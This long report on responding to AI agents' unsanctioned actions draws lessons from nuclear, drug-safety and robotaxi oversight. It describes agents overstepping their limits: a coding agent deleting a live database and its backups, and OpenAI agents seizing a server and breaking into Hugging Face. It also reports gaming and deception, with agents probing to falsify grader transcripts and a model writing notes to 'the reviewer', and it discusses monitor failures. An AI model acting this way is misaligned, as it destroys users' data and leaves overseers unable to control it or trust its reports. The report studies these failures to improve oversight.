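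The 90% range ran from $1\times10^{-4}$ to $2\times10^{-3}$, but some assumptions mattered more than that range suggests. If the analysis had not counted on portable emergency equipment, the result would have been about ten times higher, making the event a significant precursor. The event would also have been a significant precursor if staff were five times as likely to make mistakes using that equipment. As with the 737 MAX, the result depended heavily on how well people would perform in an emergency that hadn't happened.

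The high score didn't lead to an automatic penalty. The NRC asked whether other plants had the same weakness and modelled a similar storm at eight plants with different designs. The added risk was below the level at which the NRC would consider shutdown orders or other immediate action. A year after the storm, the NRC (2021) sent plant operators a notice that described the lessons and imposed no new requirements.

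The NRC's handbook also shows how one failure can count as evidence about identical equipment. In one example, a plant has three emergency generators and needs only one. Normally, the chance of losing all three with a shared cause involved is about 1 in 10,000. If one fails while running, the chance that a shared cause also disables the other two rises to about 1 in 250. If that generator is out for planned maintenance, the chance is about 1 in 4,000. Both cases leave the plant with two generators, but only a failure is evidence that something may be wrong with them.

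The same reasoning applies even more strongly to copies of an AI model if the cause is in their shared weights and not in one customer's settings.

An AI developer could also borrow the failure-memory rule. For example, when Mythos 5 proposed malicious code during the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the attack failed only because the maintainer was vigilant, so counting the attempt as harmless would give the agent undeserved credit. If one maintainer in 20 would have accepted the code (a hypothetical figure), an NRC analyst would record a 5% chance of a successful attack.

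Scoring near misses this way also prevents a long list of minor events from hiding the few that matter. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) shows that the programme identified 74 precursors in the decade to 2024, and that two of them accounted for about 65% of the total risk. Most reported events never get a detailed analysis, and in 2024 the programme screened out 141 of 165 reports at the first stage. AI companies with thousands of minor incidents could save much of their effort by screening reports in the same way, provided that the criteria don't depend on whether harm occurred.

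### Grading one patient's reaction

A doctor who reports that a patient fell ill after taking a drug faces a question much like Yue's. Either the drug or something else about the patient may have caused the illness. *Adverse drug reactions*, a 2000 article in *The Lancet*, defines an adverse drug reaction as one that "predicts hazard from future administration" and warrants treatment, prevention, a change of dose or withdrawal of the drug.

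Many assessors use a scale developed by the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC), which works with the World Health Organization (WHO) on drug safety. The table follows the UMC's *The use of the WHO-UMC system for standardised case causality assessment*.

| Category | Timing and other explanations | Stopping and restarting the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no other drug or disease can explain the event | The response to stopping points to the drug; a restart confirms it, if necessary |
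| Probable | Reasonable timing; other causes are unlikely | The response to stopping is reasonable; no restart needed |
| Possible | Reasonable timing; another cause could also explain the event | Information about stopping may be missing or unclear |
| Unlikely | Improbable timing; other causes are plausible | – |
| Conditional | Assessors need more data or are still examining it | – |
| Unassessable | The report is incomplete or contradictory, and nobody can complete or verify it | – |

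Assessors call stopping the drug a *dechallenge* and restarting it a *rechallenge*. If a rash clears up when the patient stops taking the drug and returns when the patient resumes, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. But doctors can rarely justify making someone ill again to confirm the cause, so most reports are rated "possible" or "probable". Assessors usually start with one of those ratings and check whether the evidence fits the category above or below.

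"Certain" also requires a specific, objective disorder or a recognised effect of drugs. A vague complaint such as tiredness wouldn't qualify, even if it returned when the patient restarted the drug. But a severe allergic reaction immediately after a dose of penicillin can be convincing without a restart.

According to the centre, these grades reduce disagreement between assessors, but they don't prove that the drug caused the event or measure the likelihood that it did. They also don't show how often the reaction happens.

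In drug safety, a *signal* is a possible new side effect that deserves investigation or a warning. It typically takes more than one case, according to the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Clinical assessment*. The main reason a single case might be enough is that the disorder is very rare without the drug. Suppose 10,000 people take a new drug for a week. If a disorder normally affects one person in a million each week, we would expect 0.01 cases by coincidence, so a single case is surprising. If a rash normally affects one person in a hundred each week, we would expect 100 cases, so a single report is almost no evidence that the drug causes it. Even a single case of the rare disorder should be treated with some caution, because an agency watching 1,000 such combinations of drug and disorder would see about ten single cases by chance.

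With an AI agent, the logs usually show that the agent took the action, so one case is enough to establish that it can happen. The explanation still needs grading. Based on Yue's screenshot alone, compaction would be a "possible" cause of the deletions, because the timing fits but a disposition in the model could also explain them. The simulation in which an agent deleted mail only after compaction is like a rechallenge in a different patient. It is good evidence that compaction can cause deletions, but somewhat weaker evidence that it caused the ones in her inbox.

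### Cruise and the missing details

On October 2, 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise dragged a hit-and-run victim 20 feet in San Francisco, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023). Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars.

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds for the suspension. The DMV had determined that Cruise's vehicles weren't safe for public operation. It also cited rules on misrepresenting safety information, conduct that makes testing an unreasonable risk, and practices dangerous enough to require immediate suspension. KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* reports that, according to the DMV, Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision.

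The disclosure matters statistically as well as morally. A regulator can allow for events that a company misses at random, but no simple correction works if the company might selectively leave out the worst ones. The regulator then can't rely on a clean record at all, so one misleading account can weaken the case for a system's safety more than one crash does.

The suspension was a response to more than one crash. *California suspends Cruise self-driving cars from operating in the state* (Hull and Welch, 2023) describes a series of high-profile accidents. NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023) reports that the DMV had halved the company's permitted fleet of 300 in August after a car hit a fire truck. Cruise had then updated its software to respond better to sirens and emergency vehicles, as reported in Government Fleet's *California DMV Removes Cruise's Driverless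 Vehicle Testing Permits* (2023), but that update would not obviously have helped a pedestrian under the car.

Suspending Cruise's whole driverless fleet made sense because the cars ran the same software. The DMV still let Cruise test with a safety driver, so the company could gather evidence while a person was there to intervene. The suspension had no end date, and Cruise had to meet the DMV's requirements to get its permits back.

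### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

AI developers have a large advantage over other industries because they can perform a rechallenge thousands of times without harming anyone, provided that they have kept the transcript and the model version. The FAA couldn't repeat the Lion Air flight with the same crew, and a doctor assessing a drug reaction has one patient with one medical history. An AI developer who grades a cause as only "possible" and investigates no further has therefore usually stopped too early.

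But agents work in far more varied circumstances. Every 737 MAX has much the same cockpit, and flights are similar enough for a count of them to be meaningful. Hunter could use a model of the plant that listed its pumps, generators and power lines, with failure rates from years of industry data. Nobody has such a list for an agent that may sort mail one day and buy supplies the next. Developers can still apply precursor analysis to a narrow question, such as what would have stopped this agent from deleting a live database, because the agent's permissions and the database's backups are known, but a single probability of catastrophe across all the agent's uses would be mostly guesswork.

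A thousand good reruns of an agent may also be less reassuring than a thousand successful starts of a generator, because an agent, unlike a generator, may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and behave better.

AI models are also replaced quickly. The FAA could reasonably forecast over 45 years because the same design would be flying for decades. The NRC took almost seven months to finish its analysis of the Duane Arnold storm and a year to notify other plants, but most of them were still running the same equipment. Anthropic's September assessment already compared Mythos 5 with its successor. If an investigation of an AI model is slow, few people might still be using the model when it ends, however good the findings are.

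The speed partly makes up for this, since a popular model can complete more runs in a week than an airliner makes flights in its lifetime. A developer that monitors those runs well can quickly learn a new version's rate of unsanctioned actions. The old version's record is a useful starting point, but it doesn't fully carry over, just as Boeing couldn't have relied on the record of earlier 737s to show that MCAS was safe.

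## Choosing between a patch, a restriction and a rollback

After an unsanctioned action, a developer can do anything from watching the agent more closely to shutting it down. The right response depends on what caused the action. Repairing a faulty tool won't help much if the model tends to overstep whenever it gets stuck, and retraining the model could waste months if the only cause was a missing instruction.

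### What each response changes

The earlier formula multiplied runs ($N$), circumstance ($w$) and propensity ($p$) to get the expected number of events. Multiplying again by the average harm per event, $h$, gives the expected harm:

$$\text{expected harm}=N\times w\times p\times h$$

The table lists eight responses, roughly from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Response | What it changes | Main weakness |
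|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | $h$, if somebody can intervene in time | The agent still oversteps |
| Fix the surroundings | $w$ | Works only for circumstances the developer knows about |
| Cut permissions | $h$, and $w$ if the agent loses the opportunity | The agent may need those permissions for its job |
| Block a class of action | $h$, because most attempts fail | Misses some bad actions and interrupts some good ones |
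| Retrain | $p$ | Slow, and the improvement may not carry over to new situations |
| Restrict access | $N$, and $w$ if the remaining users have safer tasks | Many users lose the model |
| Roll back | $p$, and sometimes $w$ and $h$ | Helps only if the older version behaves better |
| Stop | $N$, which falls to zero | Everybody loses the agent's work |

The order depends on who is making the change. A small firm can take a password away from its only agent in a minute, but a developer that removes a permission from millions of users' agents may break a lot of legitimate work. Monitoring also takes resources, and OpenAI estimated in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

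Rewriting an agent's standing instructions counts as fixing the surroundings, because the weights stay the same. It can still change the agent's behaviour a great deal, by moving the model from a situation where its propensity for unsanctioned action is high to one where it is low.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent does a million tasks a month. A dangerous circumstance arises in 1 task in 10,000, and the agent oversteps in 80% of those cases. It would then face 100 dangerous tasks a month and overstep in about 80 of them.

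A better model with a propensity of 0.3 would cut this to 30 events. Keeping the old model but making the circumstance 100 times rarer would cut it to 0.8, or roughly one event every five weeks. On these figures, the developer should fix the surroundings first.

But the developer can make only *known* circumstances rarer. Let $k$ be the share of dangerous tasks that come from circumstances the developer has identified and can fix. The fix then leaves

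$$80\times(1-0.99k)$$

events a month. If $k$ is one half, about 40 events remain, and the better model is the better choice. The two are equal when $k$ is about 63%. After a single event, the developer knows of one circumstance and may have little idea what $k$ is. Replications in varied scenarios can help with this. The better model has a similar weakness, because its propensity may be 0.3 only in the circumstances that somebody has tested.

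How long a fix takes also matters. At 80 events a month, about three more events would happen during a one-day repair, and 160 during two months of retraining. A developer that decides to retrain should therefore usually restrict or block something in the meantime. As with the 737 MAX, the decision to restrict should be based on the risk until the fix is ready.

Suppose the developer adds a filter that stops 95% of the bad actions, leaving four events a month. If the filter also wrongly interrupts 1 task in 1,000, it will interrupt about 1,000 legitimate tasks a month, or 13 for each event it prevents. That many interruptions are well worth accepting to prevent a deleted database, but hard to justify for a misfiled email.

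A rollback restores the older version's $p$. If that was 0.2, there will be 20 events a month, but if it was 0.9, there will be 90, and users will have lost the newer model for nothing. A rollback can also change $w$, because how often an agent gets stuck depends on how capable it is. An older version with a propensity of 0.3 that got stuck five times as often would cause 150 events a month, though a less capable agent might do less damage each time.

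### OpenAI's patch before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, days after OpenAI had repaired a related fault and resumed testing. This makes the attack the best-documented test of patching an agent's environment and continuing to run it. The tests were internal and lacked many of the safeguards that come with OpenAI's released products. An unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

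The trouble began in training, when agents that were supposed to work separately, many of them without internet access, sometimes had tasks that depended on files they couldn't reach. On May 12 one of them left a note on an internal server that supplied approved software, asking whether any other agent had a missing file. Others found the notes and added their own, until the server became a message board. By May 26 agents were also using the server to reach the internet. OpenAI had several chances to notice this, according to its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report published with it.

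| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw forbidden internet access | The significance didn't reach the leaders who handled the July outage |
| June 27 | An alert led responders to agents using the server as a message board during hacking exercises | On-call staff advised that the exercises could continue |
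| July 4–6 | The server failed under heavy agent activity, and responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control | They revoked credentials and rebuilt the server with the known weaknesses closed |
| July 7 | – | Hacking exercises resumed |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual use of credentials | They began stopping the exercises |

The repair worked for about a day. By July 8 agents had reached the internet by another route and set up a new message board. Between July 11 and 13 they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI did not link its agents to the break-in until July 20, four days after Hugging Face publicly reported it.

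The July repair reduced $w$ for the faults that OpenAI had found but did not change $p$. OpenAI had trained the research model while the message board and the internet access existed. In one of the training runs that contributed to the model, attempts to probe the infrastructure and serious cases of unauthorised communication both became more common, and some of the probing attempts had earned rewards. Rebuilding the server wiped the messages, but the agents could still start another board.

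By July 5, OpenAI had evidence suggesting that the agents were disposed to look for a way round any obstacle. Over about six weeks and in several separate runs, they had improvised a way to communicate, reached the internet and taken control of the server. That fits such a disposition much better than it fits a mere leak in the server, since we'd expect agents that were only using a leak to stop once somebody closed it. But nobody seems to have connected these events. The responders on June 27 had identified the message board, yet according to OpenAI's technical report, the leaders in charge eight days later weren't aware that it existed.

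This looks easier in hindsight than it was, because we now know which alerts mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quotes OpenAI's concession that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Still, OpenAI could have tested the repair with little effort. The agents got round it within about a day, so a few days of closely supervised exercises would probably have exposed the problem before the full set resumed.

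Leaving out the exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved might also have helped, and would have been easy. The exercises came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, of which 198 were unsolved. These were 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task. Excluding them would have removed much of the dangerous circumstance, but OpenAI would have lost the part of the test that shows when a new model can do something no earlier one could.

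In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI also found that agents' propensity to attack out-of-scope systems could fall more than 100-fold when they worked with the software and system prompt of its released products. It reports that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Both results are encouraging, but they come from looking back at a known attack, and OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

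### From a patch to a pause

After July 19, OpenAI used most of the responses in the first table. It quarantined the research model's weights. In its research clusters, it paused all use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet, then restored each piece of work once it met new security requirements. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. It delayed its largest planned training run until August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and was still holding back some smaller experiments after that.

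OpenAI's account of the problem widened between July and August. On July 29, Malwarebytes' *OpenAI explains how its AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had deactivated the research model and had found no evidence of similar behaviour by other models or agents, which Malwarebytes took as presenting the attack as an isolated event. OpenAI's August account says that agents had improvised communication channels during the training of "some OpenAI models", and that GPT-5.6 Sol agents had copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. Axios also noted that on July 19 a different internal model, from the same family as the upcoming Astra, had used material left behind by earlier agents to create an administrator credential for itself. Withdrawing the research model was sensible, but doing only that would have left similar propensities in other models.

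It is unclear how much of the pause was a response to the attack. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company had separately concluded that Astra might be dangerously good at hacking, and its policy committed it to pausing development at that point. Fortune describes the pause as OpenAI's first in response to safety concerns.

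One of the new rules reverses the burden of proof. When monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27, the staff on duty had traced the alert to real activity but decided that the activity didn't require a stop. The new rule would have called for a pause in the exercises only if OpenAI had classed unauthorised communication between agents among the most severe alerts, so the list of what counts as severe matters at least as much as the 30-minute limit. OpenAI says the list it is drawing up will cover unauthorised coordination between agents.

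### What Anthropic changed

After the break-ins during its hacking exercises, Anthropic paused outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It restarted them with a classifier (an automated filter) that looks for attempts to break out of a test environment or for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

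Anthropic also asked its partners to confirm before each test that the exercise has a solution and that the environment is sealed. It asked them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". This rewording is probably the easiest fix in the case. If a model is told it has no internet access and then reaches a real website, it has reason to conclude that the website is fake. The instruction still applies even if someone has left a connection open.

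To change the model's propensity to overstep, Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and added a similar classifier to them. It had to modify that classifier so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it. Any retraining carries this risk, because a model can score better by overstepping less or by overstepping in ways the grader misses, and the developer may not be able to tell which happened.

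In April, before any of these incidents came to light, Anthropic took the more drastic step of freezing all changes to its training environments for about a month, because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating, and reinstated them only after repairs. Some flawed environments still got through, in some cases because human reviewers had dismissed an automated warning as a false alarm. OpenAI's June 27 alert failed in much the same way. Adding more monitors does not by itself fix such a failure, because people can dismiss the new warnings too.

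In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken further unintended actions on real websites and that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its August guidance had allowed tests with internet access if partners could reliably detect and halt an agent that overstepped. The suspension removes the opportunity for such actions whatever their cause, which is a good reason to choose it when the cause is unclear. But Anthropic will also learn less about how its models behave online before customers use them there.

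### When an older version is better

The best-known rollback in AI worked well. After an April 2025 update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the problem and then restored the previous version, which took about a day. The circumstances were unusually favourable because the update had introduced the behaviour, and the previous version had been out of service for only days and had a far longer record with ordinary users than the new one.

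Rolling back is easier still before release. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview, which was still in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The model was also adding excessive caveats to score well on honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a point before the model had learned these habits. It also changed the training environments, because otherwise the model would probably have learned the same habits again.

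OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra had much the same effect as a rollback, since users stayed on earlier models. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) cites OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, who said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The reported problems included deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Nobody outside OpenAI depended on the model yet, so the company bore almost all of the loss.

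Rolling back to an older model would have been a much harder choice after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI built a test from ExploitGym's hardest tasks, with tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. On this evidence, a customer who rolled back from Astra to GPT-5.6 Sol for safety would have made things worse. But in AISI's supply-chain attack simulations, Astra attacked far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

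Both results can be right, because each model has many propensities. The developer should compare the two versions in the circumstance that led to the incident, and then in the other circumstances the older version would face if restored. If the results conflict, as they do here, the developer can give more weight to the test that better resembles the agent's job. A rollback is also less attractive when a restriction would take less effort and work equally well on both versions.

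### What a customer can change

A company that uses somebody else's agent can't retrain it, which leaves much for the company itself to do. PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses, learned this in April 2026. Brinsa (2026) describes the incident in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*. A coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working on a test system when it had a problem with its login details. It found a key to the firm's cloud provider in an unrelated file and, without asking anyone to confirm, used it to delete the storage volume that held the live customer database. The backups were deleted too. All of this took about nine seconds.

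PocketOS had given the agent explicit safety rules, but had also left a key that could delete live data where the agent could use it. The cloud provider didn't require a second confirmation. Unlike the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, this happened in ordinary commercial use, but the agent responded to an obstacle in a similar way.

Closer monitoring would not have helped, because no person can read an alert and react to it in nine seconds. Yue, by contrast, had a few minutes to run to her computer, and OpenAI gives its staff 30 minutes to assess a severe alert. An automatic block might have worked. Keeping the key away from the agent would have worked, as would storing a backup where the key could not affect it. The backup would have been useful even if PocketOS had known nothing about the model, since it reduces $h$ whatever $w$ and $p$ are.

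The developer and the customer may also reasonably decide differently about the same propensity. Suppose the agent deletes something important once in a million tasks. A developer with a million tasks a day would expect one such event every day and could measure whether a fix worked. A firm with 1,000 tasks a month would expect one in about 83 years, and might sensibly keep using the agent. But if that one event could destroy the firm, it should still spend an afternoon on permissions and backups. Switching models would be a weaker precaution, unless the firm had evidence that the other model was better at this kind of work.

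### Tools, rogue agents and warning shots

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objects to the idea of an agent going rogue. At a Reuters event in September 2026, he complained about "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" and asked why anyone would blame a tool for doing as it was told. According to Brinsa, he added that when companies had claimed a system escaped human control, audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions.

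That is mostly wrong as a description of these cases. PocketOS's agent broke its written rules. Nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face, and one of them wrote during the attack that it was "arguably unauthorized". Ferguson's argument about responsibility is much stronger. OpenAI chose to run the exercises without its usual safeguards and to resume them on July 7, so it can be responsible for an attack it didn't order, just as a dog's owner can be liable for a bite.

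What a company calls its agent may also affect the remedy it chooses. If it calls the agent a tool, it will tend to look for a bad instruction or an excess permission, and may never test whether the model would overstep elsewhere. Calling the agent rogue may lead the company to withdraw that model but leave the same permissions in place for the next one. OpenAI's case called for changes to both the model and its permissions.

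The FTC has begun to act on Ferguson's view. BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports an industry-wide inquiry into the dangers AI companies' technology poses to consumers. Hacking law fits agents less well. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, cites testimony by Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, that US hacking law is poorly equipped for them. The main statute covers someone who "intentionally" gains access to a computer, and when an agent breaks in, perhaps no person intended it. So a company charged with hacking could benefit from calling its agent autonomous, though the same description would help it little in a consumer protection case.

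OpenAI itself calls the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot", and Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated it, gave a more alarming reading in a Substack post. Platformer says her post was one of two accounts that renewed debate over whether lawmakers should do more to slow the development of the most advanced models.

About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were communicating, and about 700 of them worked together on the attack. Some also looked for ways to falsify the transcripts an automated grader would read. Cotra had expected to find that a few agents had escaped separately. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case was a single agent tampering with a test. Cotra argued that another jump of that size could lead agents to set up a lasting, hidden operation inside an AI company and draw later models into it. She also thought the world might not get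 another warning this plain, because agents that tried harder to hide might not leave such clear evidence.

Two points are weak evidence of a trend, and the circumstances may explain part of the jump. OpenAI had given its agents extremely hard tasks, a lot of time to reason and, unintentionally, a way to talk to each other. In its technical report, OpenAI also said it had found little evidence that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers rather than the automated grader. Cotra accepts that the grader was their target, but points out that people read the same transcripts.

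Her argument about detection doesn't depend on the trend. If agents get better at concealment, people will notice a smaller share of events, and the number of known incidents could fall while the real number rises. A developer that waits for a second clear event before doing anything expensive is assuming it would see one. This is a good reason to spend more on monitoring and on finding the cause after the first event, even for someone who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely.

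In 2024 Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that a developer might keep using a model even after catching it trying to escape. People at the company could point to the many odd things that models had done by mistake and say that this was probably another one. Stopping would also be expensive, and competitors would carry on.

The events of 2026 mostly support his view. The exercises continued despite the signs that OpenAI's staff saw in late May and on June 27, and the takeover of the server in July interrupted them for only a couple of days. A longer pause came only after a break-in at another company. Even then, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some of their work but "neither is stopping". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI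 era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), about six weeks after disclosing its part in the attack.

Competition also seems to have mattered. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. By August, Anthropic was calling for a lawful and verifiable mechanism to slow the whole industry, which would remove the worry that a company that pauses alone will fall behind.

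Even if Shlegeris's prediction is right, the developers were not necessarily wrong. Stopping everything is the correct response only if less drastic measures would leave too much expected harm, and a pause with strict conditions for restarting may achieve most of the same benefit. Some evidence also counts against the bleakest version of his view. OpenAI accepted a costly delay to its largest training run, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results rather than an actual attack.

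## Which incidents the law requires developers to report

As of December 2026, several laws also require developers to report some unsanctioned actions to a government. But their definitions leave out most of the incidents that made the news that year.

### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to *frontier developers*, companies that have trained or started training a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. A *large* frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Frontier developers must report any *critical safety incident*. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), this means any of the following:

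- Somebody accesses, changes or copies a frontier model's weights without authority, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and does harm. The risk must be one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must help to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.
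- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury."
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to undermine that developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". The deception must also be of a kind that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

Only SB 53's deception clause can apply before someone is hurt or a billion dollars is lost. The loss-of-control clause requires an injury, no matter how badly the developer lost control. If an agent wiped a hospital's records, for example, that clause would apply only if a patient was harmed. The law doesn't define "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques".

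The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report to OES needs to include only the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

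OES takes reports through a confidential portal, which its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* opens to both developers and the public. OES must review developers' reports and may review the public's. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From January 1, 2027, OES must send the governor and legislature a yearly summary of the reports without names.

The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large frontier developer that fails to report. That is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the law's revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty section doesn't apply to them.

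### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of that year. Arnold and Llerena note in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026) that both laws define a critical safety incident exactly as California does.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that one has, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The second trigger may matter more than the shorter deadline. In California, a company might argue that it hadn't "discovered" a critical safety incident until its lawyers had finished deciding whether the event was one, but that argument would be harder to make in New York.

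It's less clear whose knowledge counts. At OpenAI, on-call staff knew about the agents' message board in June, but the leaders who handled the server's failure in July didn't. If such facts supported a reasonable belief that a reportable incident had occurred, a court might have to decide whether the company "learned" them when its on-call staff did.

Under New York's law, developers send their reports to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the state's financial regulator. DIGIT opened its registration portal for large frontier developers on November 10, and the reports will be exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first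 violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so people harmed by an agent can't sue under it, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk.

New York had earlier passed a broader definition in the first version of the RAISE Act. It included a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user", provided that the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording describes many unsanctioned actions, although companies could still have disputed the evidence of increased risk. An amendment published by the New York State Senate repealed and replaced this version before it took effect.

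Unlike the other two states, Illinois requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to do so. An auditor might find an incident that a developer overlooked or wrongly decided not to report.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires reports of *serious incidents*. These are incidents or malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to any of the following:

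- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This threshold is much lower than California's, since it does not require 50 victims or a billion dollars in damage. But some harm still has to occur, and the Act has no equivalent of the deception clause.

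One reporting duty applies to providers of the largest general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, which is a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission's power to fine providers began a year later.

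The EU's Code of Practice, which companies can follow voluntarily to show that they comply, sets deadlines for the first report. Providers have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. They should then send updates at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The cybersecurity category matters most for agents, because a break-in can be serious without injuring anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code.

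Companies that sell *high-risk* AI systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or medical devices, have a separate duty to report to national authorities. The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of the high-risk rules. In May 2026, EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

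| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services | Yearly summary without names, from 2027 | $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | DIGIT | Individual reports stay confidential | $1 million, then $3 million |
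| EU AI Act, largest general-purpose models | Providers | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office | No general duty to publish | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | National authorities | No general duty to publish | Set by each country |

### No general federal rule in the United States

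Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, noted in September 2026 that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. The nearest thing to a federal reporting duty is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Once the government finishes the rules, it will require operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. If an agent broke into a covered operator's systems, the duty to report would fall on that operator, which may not know that an AI agent was responsible.

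Four years after Congress passed that law, the government still hadn't settled which incidents were reportable, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). AI laws could run into the same problem. The institute raised the delay in a critique of a proposed federal framework for frontier AI, which also relies on the phrase "critical safety incident". The proposal would leave a federal AI standards centre to develop the missing measurements later, with the companies it was measuring.

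If Congress passes a reporting rule, developers may not have to report separately to California. SB 53 lets OES designate a federal rule that is at least as strict, and developers could then comply with that rule instead.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test of Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The model had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved homicides.

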